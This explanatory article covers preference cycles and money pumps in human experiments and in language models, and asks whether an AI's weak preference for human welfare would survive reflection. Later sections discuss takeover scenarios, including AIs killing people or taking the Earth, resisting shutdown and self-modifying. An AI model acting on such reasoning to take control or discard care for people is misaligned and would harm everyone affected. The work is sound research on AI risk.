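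Ordinary markets might still teach people to be consistent, because each bad price can leave them worse off. James Cox and David Grether (1996) had groups of five people bid to sell the same bet five times in a row. The lowest bidder sold it at the second-lowest price, and the others played it. Among people who chose the P bet, the share who had put a higher price on the $ bet fell from 75% with the first prices to 28% with the fifth. Among those who chose the $ bet, the share who had put a higher price on the P bet rose from 8% to 33%. The remaining reversals looked more like random error than a systematic pattern.

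The experiment also varied whether people priced the P bet or the $ bet first. None of these studies comes closer to changing the order, but people still always chose between the two bets after giving both sets of prices.

Loomes and colleagues suggest another reason for the fall. People in repeated auctions tend to move their bids towards prices they have already seen, even when those prices have no bearing on what the good is worth to them. In these auctions the selling price was the second-lowest of five bids, so it was usually below the typical bid. Bids for $ bets vary more than bids for P bets, so they had further to fall. The price of the $ bet could therefore come down without anybody noticing or correcting an inconsistency.

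To remove this bias, Loomes and colleagues used the median bid as the market price. They divided 175 students into groups of five or seven, who traded a $ bet with a 19% chance of £18 and a P bet with an 81% chance of £4. Each auction ran for six rounds, and at the end every student chose between the two bets.

| | P bet chosen, $ bet priced higher | $ bet chosen, P bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|
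| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose from 59 to 61 in the selling auctions and from 49 to 53 in the buying auctions. Yet the average selling price of the $ bet fell from £5.39 to £4.14, while that of the P bet fell only from £3.49 to £3.15. A lower price for the $ bet repairs a person's cycle only if it ends up below that person's price for the P bet. If Loomes and colleagues had looked only at average prices, they might have wrongly concluded that the students were repairing their preferences.

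Markets did remove a different anomaly in the same experiment. People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it, but this gap had largely disappeared from market prices by the sixth round. The students may have learned from the auctions not to ask high and bid low as if they were haggling, while still pricing bets by starting from the prize.

Other evidence suggests that familiarity and real money can reduce inconsistency even when no one exploits it. Peter Bohm (1994) asked finance students to choose between 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months and 1,200 in fifteen months, and to bid for both. Among people who answered hypothetically and chose the earlier payment, between 62% and 81% put a higher price on the later one. When 32 students bid for real claims, only 15% did, and the opposite reversal was about as common, at 18%. These students had just one pair to think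 about and knew the subject well, so the result may not extend to less familiar goods.

### Anchors and the order of questions

Pricing experiments provide more direct evidence that order matters. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec played an unpleasant sound to 90 students, then asked how much they would need to be paid to listen to it for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Some students priced the shortest duration first and others the longest.

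| Duration | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups sensibly asked for more money to endure a longer sound, but the students who began with the shortest sound asked for almost $2 more than the other group at every duration. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have only a vague idea of what such an experience is worth, so they choose a partly arbitrary first price and then keep their later prices consistent with it. On this account, the students are like the leader whose earlier answers were binding, except that their first answer fixes a price level rather than a ranking.

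Irrelevant numbers can influence the first price. In another experiment, 44 students priced three different sounds. Before pricing each one, they said whether they would listen to it again for a given sum. The sums were 10, 50 and then 90 cents for some students, and 90, 50 and then 10 cents for others. By the last sound, everyone had seen the same three sums, but those who had started with 10 cents asked for an average of 45 cents to hear it again, while those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63. The first sum affected the students' prices more than the latest one did, even though it had come with a different sound.

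Neither experience nor competition removed these effects. When 53 students bid against one another in small groups, bids within each group drew closer together over nine rounds, but groups that had seen a low number at the start did not converge with groups that had seen a high one. The average bid to hear a 60-second sound was $2.11 in the high-number groups and 67 cents in the low-number groups.

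The effects may be smaller for everyday goods. In the best-known of these experiments, Ariely and colleagues asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Students with numbers in the top fifth were willing to pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *Re-examining coherent arbitrariness for the evaluation of common goods and simple lotteries*, repeated the procedure with common goods and found much weaker effects.

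Even the strong effects changed prices much more than rankings. More than 95% of the business students put a higher price on the keyboard than on a cordless trackball, whatever their social security number. The students who had priced the sounds of different lengths also ranked the sound against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. Neither the order of the durations nor the number they had started with detectably affected these rankings.

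When a preference cycle includes money, people may change their preferences between a good and a sum of money more readily than their preference between two goods. This fits their tendency to lower the $ bet's price and keep their choice of bet. It also makes these experiments a poor guide to cycles like the prize-winner's, in which all three preferences are between goods.

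## What plays the part of offers for a trained AI

A person in a money pump has one memory and one set of preferences, and any change of mind happens during the trading. A language model's preferences, meaning its reliable tendencies to choose one option over another, depend on its weights, the numbers that determine its responses. Developers set the weights during training and usually leave them fixed afterwards, while many copies of the model work for different users. A copy can therefore refuse a trade without any lasting change in the model, and training can change the model's preferences even if nobody offers it a trade.

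At least three processes might break a cycle in such a system.

| Process | What counts as an offer | What the system remembers | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A choice in a practice episode, or a pair of answers with one marked as better | Nothing between episodes, except through the weights | The weights, and with them the preferences |
| Deployment | A choice that a user, a task or another agent presents | The current conversation, and any notes it can read later | Usually only what this copy does |
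| Reflection | A conflict the system finds among its own preferences | Whatever it works out or writes down on the way | Its stated policy, or its weights if it can retrain itself |

### Cycles in language models' choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They usually asked each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the options. They then estimated how often the preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, and was below 1% in the largest.

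A low rate can still leave many cycles. A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million triples, so a model for which 0.5% of them are cyclic would have more than 100,000 cycles.

The rate also depends on the task. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), models judged which of two long answers to a question was better, and their judgments formed cycles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Random choice would give 25%. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), several models favored tradition over conformity 70% of the time and conformity over stimulation 80% of the time, but split evenly between tradition and stimulation. No single ranking fits these choices, though they don't form a full cycle.

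In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that tests like that of Mazeika and colleagues make models look more consistent than they are. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version A+ to A, it should also prefer A+ to B. If it prefers B to A+, its preferences form the cycle A+≻A≻B≻A+. Ajayi and colleagues built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each.

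When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. A better version should also win at least as often as a worse one against the outside statements, but this held all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases. The rate ranged from 10.1% for a model trained only on text prediction to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. Larger models were not reliably better, and GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4.

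This test is demanding because a ladder fails if a better version wins one fewer comparison out of 20, which need not mean that the model has a cycle. The win rates followed a steady trend closely, with an average R² of 0.93. The study shows that random triples can miss inconsistencies among similar options, but it doesn't show how many of those inconsistencies are cycles.

Some inconsistencies may come from a model switching between several consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* gives an example in which GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The seven models in the study made inconsistent choices even when the wording and the order of the options were fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices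 better than a single ranking did, especially for moral dilemmas, but the study did not look for these rankings inside the models.

If this explanation is right, such a model resembles the three colleagues choosing plates, and none of its rankings contains a cycle. Suppose it uses the ranking A≻B≻C with probability p, B≻C≻A with probability q, and C≻A≻B with probability r. It then chooses C over A with probability q + r = 1 − p. Its usual choices form a cycle as long as p, q and r are all below one half. If p rises above one half, the model usually chooses A over C, so the link C≻A is dropped even though the three rankings stay the same.

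### Training

Training can penalize wasteful trades even if nobody is trying to exploit the model. *Agency and Coherence* quotes an example from Yudkowsky in which a system trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. If its reward depends on how many apples it has, training will make this series of trades less likely.

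Often, by choosing the reward, developers also determine which preference is dropped. Suppose a model earns 3 points for ending an episode with B, 2 for C and 1 for A, minus a small penalty for each swap. These points already form a ranking, so training pushes the model towards B≻C≻A and against A≻B, as long as the episodes include the relevant choices.

The order of offers matters more if the reward counts only the money and ignores the plates. Suppose every episode starts with A, the trader makes his three usual offers at a dollar each, and the first refusal ends the episode. The model accepts each offer with probability p = 0.9. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, which has a separate adjustable number for each choice, the average first adjustment against a swap is proportional to the product in the last column.

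| Offer | Chance of reaching it | p(1 − p) | Expected cost of accepting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C for A | 1.00 | 0.09 | $2.71 | 0.244 |
| B for C | 0.90 | 0.09 | $1.90 | 0.154 |
| A for B | 0.81 | 0.09 | $1.00 | 0.073 |

The expected cost of a swap includes the cost of the swaps likely to follow it. Training therefore discourages the first swap fastest, and as the model learns to refuse it, the model rarely reaches the other two. Once the model accepts C for A only 10% of the time, it would still accept B for C about two thirds of the time and A for B about 85% of the time. If every episode started with B instead, training would discourage accepting A for B fastest. If episodes started equally often with each option, training would discourage all three swaps.

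Differences in strength can outweigh this effect. If the model initially accepts C for A with probability 0.99, B for C with probability 0.9 and A for B with probability 0.6, training reduces its acceptance of A for B fastest, whichever option it starts with. In either case, the model might only be learning not to pay for swaps, with its preferences unchanged.

Developers also train models on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and these markings can contain a cycle. A model that can learn each pair separately fits the data best by reproducing the cycle. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a model this way, using votes from simulated citizens as the target. They collected votes on each pair separately, so the procedure didn't rule out cycles in the target.

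Suppose the model can give each option only a single score. Training on a pair raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount until the winner is 8 points ahead.

| After training on | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| then B≻C | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| then C≻A | −5 | 2 | 3 |

When this simple model is trained on the three pairs in separate stages, it ends with C≻B≻A, so only C≻A, the last preference trained, survives. In any other order, too, only the last preference survives. If the developers mix the pairs instead, the result depends on how frequent each one is. With an even mix, the best-fitting scores are equal and the model is indifferent between all three options. With five examples of C≻A for every three of B≻C and one of A≻B, the best-fitting scores reverse only A≻B.

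Real models fall somewhere between learning every pair separately and giving each option one score. Later training can change their preferences. After Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 questions, its agreement with the simulated citizens on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that fine-tuning could give a model a chosen attitude to risk. But neither study trained two copies of a model on two conflicting sets of preferences in opposite orders. Comparing those copies with a third trained on a mixture of the two sets would show whether a preference prevailed because it was trained last.

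Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained small language models against an adversary that searched for profitable bets against their probabilities, and penalized the models for any profit the adversary could guarantee. The profit from contradictory answers about a statement and its negation fell by a factor of about 100, but in half the runs the model collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded accurate probabilities solved this problem.

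This experiment was about beliefs, but preferences could collapse in a similar way. A trader can't pump an agent that is indifferent between all three sets of plates and refuses to pay for any swap. If training penalized only exploitable choices, it might remove all three preferences. Something else in the training would have to favor a preference for the model to keep it.

### Deployment

A deployed copy can refuse a trade today and accept it tomorrow. Suppose a purchasing agent stops trading after losing $10 but starts each session with no record of earlier ones. It begins with A, and the trader charges a dollar per swap. The first session ends with the agent holding C and refusing B. The next day it accepts B, and it ends that session holding B. After the third session it holds A again and has paid $30. Its refusals never removed a link from the cycle, because each one lasted only until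 the session ended.

The trader could also make one offer to each of three copies of the AI that buy for the same company. Each copy would see a single attractive swap, so a rule against buying back an earlier option would never apply. Copies that share a record of past trades could notice the cycle. If they also treat earlier answers as settled, as the leader did with his crafty advisor, the order in which they record their preferences will determine which preference they overrule.

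The trader need not intend to exploit anyone. Grace imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for no more than it had for $5. Each decision looks reasonable if the assistant compares only the two memberships on offer.

A model's choice can also depend on which option comes first. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and $3,000, it always picked whichever was listed as option A. It consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. The researchers interpret always choosing A as a way of expressing indifference when the model has to pick one. Their fitted utilities predicted other choices better when they averaged over both orders, which supports this interpretation.

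A trader may still be able to exploit such indifference. If GPT-4o has the same habit for every sum from $2,500 to $3,500, the trader can list the car first and sell it to the model for $3,500, then list the money first and buy the car back for $2,500. The model loses $1,000 a round, though it strictly prefers neither the car nor the money at those prices.

Order can also affect how strong a preference is. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, moving an investment within the list could change how much a model valued it. Adding a clearly worse third investment could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The models' rankings stayed fairly stable, so these effects changed their choices mainly when the options were close. But a trader who charges a fixed fee relies on how strong each preference is, so which preference gives way first could depend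 on how he lists the options.

Models' choices change more when the task changes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. The models chose either without any context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Each of 300 tests compared two contexts, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of the tests. Changing the context had a much larger effect than rewording the prompt.

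In another experiment, with 50 outcomes, the broad ranking stayed the same across tasks but the exchange rates did not. For example, the number of lives in one region that a model treated as equal to one life in another could change with the task. The median change across all exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. A preference that gives way when a model writes a news article may therefore return when it writes a Reddit post, even without retraining.

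Training on text from many authors could produce this kind of dependence on context. Dragonevskiy considers a model that has learned from two groups of authors, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. Suppose the group asserting the claim wrote 80% of the formal text and 20% of the casual text. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80% in a formal context and 20% in a casual one. Someone could buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true from the model for 20 cents in a casual context, sell it back for 80 cents in a formal one, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim was true. More data would not help, because the model already predicts the text perfectly. If the two groups had different preferences, a model could learn a different ranking for each style in the same way.

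Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated how much a trader could gain from such inconsistencies in models' beliefs. They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return would fall in various ranges. In one example, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% for two neighboring ranges but 81.67% for the two combined. A set of bets at those odds guarantees a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar did not place any bets or let the models revise their answers, so they did not test how the models would respond to being exploited.

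### Reflection

A system that examines its own preferences might see the whole cycle at once and resolve it regardless of the order of offers. If it meets the conflicts one at a time, their order can affect the outcome. Even a language model given all three preferences together reads them in some sequence, which could affect its answer. Grace suspects that an agent may have no well-defined right way to correct its own incoherence, and that what it does will depend on its design.

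Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment to this in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long superseded, on the card game Dominion. For 50 random sets of six cards, they asked the model which card in each pair it would rather have and looked for cycles. They then showed the model one of its cycles and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the cycle. GPT-4 had fewer cycles and chose to remove them every time, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes chose to keep them.

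Some of the six wordings asked about keeping the cycle and others about removing it, so GPT-4 wasn't simply saying yes. But agreeing to remove a cycle is easier than removing it, and Lucassen and colleagues do not report which preference the models would have given up or whether they chose differently afterwards.

Ajayi and colleagues found some evidence that thinking before each choice makes models more consistent. Turning on reasoning raised the share of ladders that passed their test from 25.3% to 58.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 54.1% to 74.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 41.3% to 58.6% for the full GPT-5.4. It also helped two of the three other models they tested with and without reasoning, but lowered the third, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. The models made each choice separately, without seeing their earlier answers, so they were not noticing and repairing cycles.

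Another result from Mazeika and colleagues suggests that the strength of a preference might matter when a model reflects on its preferences. They asked models to evaluate futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to dislike these futures more when the original preference was stronger. A model with this tendency might choose to give up the weakest preference in a cycle. But Mazeika and colleagues calculated strength from fitted utilities, which a cycle doesn't have, and they didn't ask the models to choose between two possible reversals.

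No published experiment appears to have broken a language model's preference cycle and recorded which link it dropped. Researchers could run one as follows:

- Find triples of options for which the model chooses each link at least 90% of the time in separate sessions, in both option orders and several wordings.
- Measure the strength of each link, for example by asking what the model would pay for each swap.
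- Start identical copies of the model with each of the three options, make the same offers to all of them, and ask each copy to settle on a ranking when it stops trading.
- Fine-tune each copy on its own transcripts, because otherwise the whole cycle is likely to return in the next session.
- Offer all three pairs again in new sessions, without fees or any mention of the trades, and compare the answers with those of a copy fine-tuned on unrelated conversations.

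If the weakest preference gave way whichever option the model started from, strength would predict the result better than order. This experiment would be cleaner than one with people, because the same model can start from all three options with no memory of the other attempts. A shorter version could test reflection by showing the model all three preferences in random order and asking which it would give up.

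### Whether anything pushes an AI to repair its cycles

This matters only if something makes an AI repair its preference cycles. The force towards coherence that Grace described can act in three ways. An agent may have reason to reform itself, the people or processes that create it may make it more consistent, and consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones.

The routes could lead to different repairs. An agent that reforms itself might keep the preferences it holds most strongly. Developers would be more likely to remove whichever preference causes them trouble. Competition selects among whole agents, so any repair that prevents the losses could survive.

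AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), whose main author is Grace, lists four conditions that must hold for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the problem, face a large enough risk of loss to make it a priority, treat that loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. GPT-4's answers about the Dominion cards suggest that a model may say it wants to change once someone shows it a cycle, but they don't show that GPT-4 would have found the cycle itself or could have changed its own weights.

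Grace does not claim that the force is strong, and points out that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that this may be weak evidence about machines, because the force depends on how hard it is to reform, and well-designed computers have done quickly what took evolution a very long time.

An agent could also become more consistent without inspecting all its preferences. After one round of swaps, the prize-winner may learn to recognize that kind of situation and avoid it. As she meets other situations in which her preferences conflict, she can learn a separate habit for each, and she is likely to keep each habit that saves her something. Markets become more consistent in a similar way, as traders find and exploit one price difference after another.

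This gradual process would not remove a cycle that never causes a noticeable loss. The result would also depend on which conflicts the agent happens to meet, since it learns from them. For a language model with fixed weights, the habits would have to form during training or persist in its notes.

A common objection is that hardly anyone could run a money pump on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Most money pumps need a trader who knows the victim's preferences and can keep making offers. An AI might learn to avoid exploitation in financial markets without applying that lesson to its other preferences. Repairing a cycle also requires the agent to give up a preference it currently holds, so it may reasonably decide to leave a harmless cycle alone.

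The objection is strong against the idea that a clever trader will force every AI to become consistent, but weaker against the idea that ordinary waste will push AIs that way. *Agency and Coherence* describes simple self-copying machines that respond to each situation by turning it into another. Some go in circles, turning one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. Machines that don't go in circles reach useful situations more reliably and leave more copies, even though nobody exploits the ones that do. Once consistent agents are common, they add to the pressure by seeking out inconsistent ones.

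Training a model on its own provides some of this pressure toward consistency, but less than an environment full of agents trying to exploit it. A reader of *Agency and Coherence* also pointed out that an agent that makes occasional inconsistent choices may still beat a perfectly consistent one if it decides faster.

A superintelligence might also face other AIs capable of exploiting it. People who expect advanced AI to be coherent usually mean that it will be consistent enough in practice that humans could not rely on its inconsistencies to shut it down. An AI could meet that standard and still have cycles among options it rarely has to choose between.

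The pressure is therefore likely to be strongest for preferences that affect rewards in training or expose the AI to frequent losses later. A cycle among options that rarely appear in training, and that nobody trades, could last as long as the AI does.

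## Whether a weak preference for human welfare would survive

During training, an AI rarely has to choose between sparing humanity and using the whole Earth for something else, so it might not notice a preference cycle containing this choice until much later, when it reflects on what it wants. Writers on AI risk have argued mostly about whether and how an AI that had taken control of the world would care about people, and less about whether an existing preference for human welfare would last.

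### Caring a little

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reprints a debate between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Oliver Habryka. Christiano starts from how people treat weaker creatures. By "kindness" he means caring at least slightly about whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want, enough to make a trivial effort on their behalf. He measures kindness by the share of its resources an agent would spend on them, and he thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth. An AI only a millionth as kind as that would still spend a trillionth of its resources on people.

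Christiano argues that nobody has good grounds for being confident that an AI wouldn't be kind, though he doesn't claim to know that it would be. Humans are our only example of smart minds, and they turned out to be slightly kind. Developers train AIs to imitate people and reward them for appearing kind. The more varied and disorderly an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them favor people. But disorderly preferences are also more likely to contain cycles, so the AIs most likely to pick up a slight preference for human welfare may also have the most cycles to break.

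Soares accepts that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in precisely the right way. He doubts that it would find that way, and he also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay $5 for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. His ranking is consistent, with helping the fish develop first, satisfying their present wishes second, and presumably ignoring them last. He still prefers satisfying their wishes to ignoring them, but this preference doesn't affect what he does as long as helping them develop costs the same.

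Some of the probabilities in this debate are easy to misattribute, because each side sometimes summarizes the other. The table also includes an estimate that Christiano gave in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*

| Estimate | What it refers to | Who states it | Whose view it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | An AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to kindness | Christiano | Soares's and Yudkowsky's, as he understands them |
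| 5% and about 0% | Aliens would be nice, and machine-learning systems would be nice | Christiano | Yudkowsky's, as he understands it |
| 50%, which arguments might lower to 10% but not to 0.1% | An AI would care a little about other creatures' preferences | Soares | Christiano's, as he understands it |
| Could fall to 50%, but not to 10% | An AI would care a bit about the civilization that created it | Christiano | His own |
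| Perhaps no higher than 90% | Most ways of caring a little would still end with people dead | Soares | His own |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | An AI with unintended goals would keep people around but warp them | Soares | His own |
| About 50% | An AI takeover would kill billions of people | Christiano | His own |

Soares's summary therefore allows for a lower figure than Christiano accepts. None of these numbers is an estimate of how likely an AI that already has a preference for human welfare is to keep it after reflection.

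### What reflection might remove

Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to that question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including a preference for free people getting what they want, and so spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on that. They doubt that AIs would pick up preferences so readily, and suspect that doing so is a human quirk related to peer pressure and our tribal past. In a footnote they add that even if "something like that" got into a young AI, they mostly wouldn't expect it to survive once the AI began to reflect and modify itself.

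In the footnote, "something like that" seems to mean the habit of picking up preferences, not the preference for free people getting what they want. An AI could lose the habit and keep every preference it already had, just as an adult can stop developing new tastes and still like the food she grew up with. The footnote therefore only weakly supports the claim that a pro-human preference would disappear.

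The supplement supports that claim more directly in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, where Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI is liable to remove any small beginnings of curiosity and kindness when it reflects. In their example, an AI may begin with an impulse to explore and later learn to calculate when exploring is worth the effort. The AI can then replace the impulse with the calculation, unless it has grown fond of the impulse. Kindness might be lost in the same way if the AI had been kind only because people rewarded it. Once it could work out when pleasing people would benefit it, it would no longer need any inclination to please them.

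This explains how an AI could lose a habit that serves some other purpose, but not why it would give up something it wants for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give a reason to expect it to keep such a preference. They imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall. It reflects that wanting these cheesecakes leads to more of them, which it considers good, so it has no reason to change. An AI with even a slight preference for people to survive could reason the same way.

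They also expect chance to play a large part. Several people they know trace their adult outlook to a single thought they had at five, six or seven, and doubt they would have had it later. Small differences in the early thoughts of a self-modifying AI could likewise decide which of its preferences survive. If that is right, nobody should be confident that kindness would survive or that it wouldn't.

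Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, asks whether reflection favors some kinds of preference over others. He calls a preference consequentialist if it concerns the state of the world after the agent has acted, especially long after, such as wanting people to be alive in a thousand years. Other preferences, such as wanting to be a good friend, can also concern what happens along the way. According to one argument, when an AI with both kinds reflects, the consequentialist preferences will squash the others.

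Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or at least overstated, though he is unsure. In his view, people who make the argument sometimes treat optimization as an outside force acting on the AI, when an AI optimizes whatever it wants to, by methods it wants to use. They also tend to imagine its other preferences as rules it follows grudgingly while looking for loopholes. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend doesn't look for loopholes in friendship, and may apply all her intelligence to being one.

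A reader of *Foom & Doom 2* replied that an AI might pass only some of its preferences on to its successors. If it objects only to committing murder itself, it need not build a successor with the same objection. If it wants more people to be alive, it has a reason to build a successor that wants this too. Byrnes answered that some preferences fit neither case. An AI could want people to keep their power continuously. This preference isn't only about the distant future, but it still gives the AI a reason to build successors that share it. He also suggested that a sense of responsibility might carry over, because someone who builds a robot to murder a friend has still been a bad friend.

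By this reasoning, a preference for human survival is more likely to last than a reluctance to harm people. However, Byrnes expects that without a conceptual breakthrough, future AIs will not be even slightly nice, so reflection would have no kindness to remove.

An AI might also leave its preferences alone. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to, because an improved AI would threaten the original much as a smarter-than-human AI threatens people. An AI that thought this way could keep its preference cycles for a long time. But fixing one inconsistency is a much smaller step than creating a more capable rival, so the argument may not apply to minor repairs. Yudkowsky and Soares guess in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that current AIs probably don't yet prefer to be different,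 although they may say they do.

### A small share and a small margin

Coherence gives an AI no reason to change a preference that isn't part of a cycle. An AI can give human welfare a millionth of the weight it gives to building factories and still have a consistent ranking. If it gives up a few factories to keep people alive, it gets something it wants more, so this isn't the kind of loss that a money pump exposes.

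Whether such a slight preference affects what the AI does depends on how much the AI must give up to act on it. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Keeping the Earth livable might delay its growth by about a month. On these figures, an AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for people would easily spare them, but one willing to give up only a tenth of a trillionth would not.

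How much an AI must give up to spare people could also change suddenly. Christiano thinks people are most likely to die after a takeover if powerful AIs are fighting one another, because moving a couple of days faster could then win one of them a much larger share of everything. An AI in that position might kill people even though it cared about them as much as before.

A preference can be weak in two senses. The agent may devote only a small share of its resources to it, or may favor one option over another by only a small margin. Most people spend very little on salt because it is cheap, but many would pay far more than the shop price if they had to. An AI might likewise use a trillionth of its resources on people because that was enough, but be willing to use a thousand times as much if necessary.

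The difference matters when the preference belongs to a cycle. Suppose an AI is choosing between three plans for the Earth:

- H: leave the Earth to people.
- X: cover the Earth with factories and let everyone die.
- Y: cover the Earth with factories, but first store a record of everyone's brain.

The factories would increase its resources by 10 trillionths, and the records would use 1 trillionth. Like the prize-winner, it uses different standards in different comparisons. It prefers H to X because people survive. When it compares Y with H, it regards a stored record as equivalent to a living person, so it prefers Y, which also gives it the factories. When it compares X with Y, it regards the records as useless data, so it prefers X. Its preferences form the cycle H≻X≻Y≻H.

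The table shows the margins, in trillionths of its resources, for two versions of this AI.

| Most it would give up to keep people alive | H≻X | X≻Y | Y≻H | Ranking after dropping the weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 1 | 9 | Y≻H≻X |
| 10.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 9 | X≻Y≻H |

Neither version would spend more than a billionth of its resources on people. In the first, the pro-human preference is by far the strongest in the cycle, because the other two concern only the small amounts at stake on Earth, so a rule that drops the weakest preference would keep it. The same rule would drop it in the second, where it barely wins its comparison. We therefore can't expect the pro-human preference to be the weakest in its cycle just because the AI would spend a small share of its total resources on people.

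People might not benefit even from the first version. It still prefers H to X, but Y is now its favorite plan, so it stores a record of everyone's brain and takes the Earth. Soares says most people he meets would count that as death, even if the AI later ran the records in a simulation.

### One preference in several cycles

There could be many plans like Y, such as moving people to another planet, keeping a few thousand of them, or replacing them with copies the AI finds more agreeable. Each plan might form its own cycle with H and X. Suppose the pro-human link H≻X belongs to k cycles of the form H≻X≻Y≻H, each with a different Y. The AI settles one link at a time in random order, and its earlier answers bind it, as the leader's did. This model is original to this reference.

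With one cycle, the AI drops H≻X only if that question comes last, so the link survives with probability 2/3. With more cycles, any one of them could remove it. To find the probability of survival, imagine that each question arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, and that the question about H and X arrives at time t. In any given cycle, each of the other two links has probability t of coming earlier, so both come earlier with probability t². If they do, they already put X above H, and the pro-human link is lost. One cycle therefore leaves the link intact with probability 1 − t², and all k cycles do so with probability (1 − t²)^k. Averaging over t gives

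P(H≻X survives) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t²)^k dt = 2/3 × 4/5 × … × 2k/(2k + 1).

For H to become the AI's favorite plan, it must also end up above every Y. If H≻X survives, each cycle must lose either X≻Y or Y≻H, and in this model the two are equally likely to be lost. H comes first only if every cycle loses Y≻H, so with k cycles, the probability that H comes first is the probability that H≻X survives divided by 2^k.

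| Number of cycles (k) | H≻X survives | H becomes the favorite plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.09 | Practically 0 |

The probability that the preference survives falls slowly: when k is large, quadrupling the number of cycles roughly halves it. The probability that H becomes the favorite falls much faster. With ten cycles, the AI still prefers leaving the Earth to people over killing them in more than a quarter of cases, but if all the other plans are available, it leaves the Earth to them in only about one case in 3,800. Some of those other plans might be better for people than H, and it would do no harm if the AI chose one of them instead.

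These figures can't be read as a forecast, because nobody knows how many cycles a future AI's preference for human welfare would belong to, and it could belong to none. The model assumes that every order of the questions is equally likely, that the AI never reopens a question, that its preferences change to match its answers, and that the strength of a preference doesn't affect whether it survives. It also leaves out comparisons between one Y and another, which would create further cycles. With two cycles, adding a question about the two Ys lowers the probability of survival slightly, from 8/15 to 31/60.

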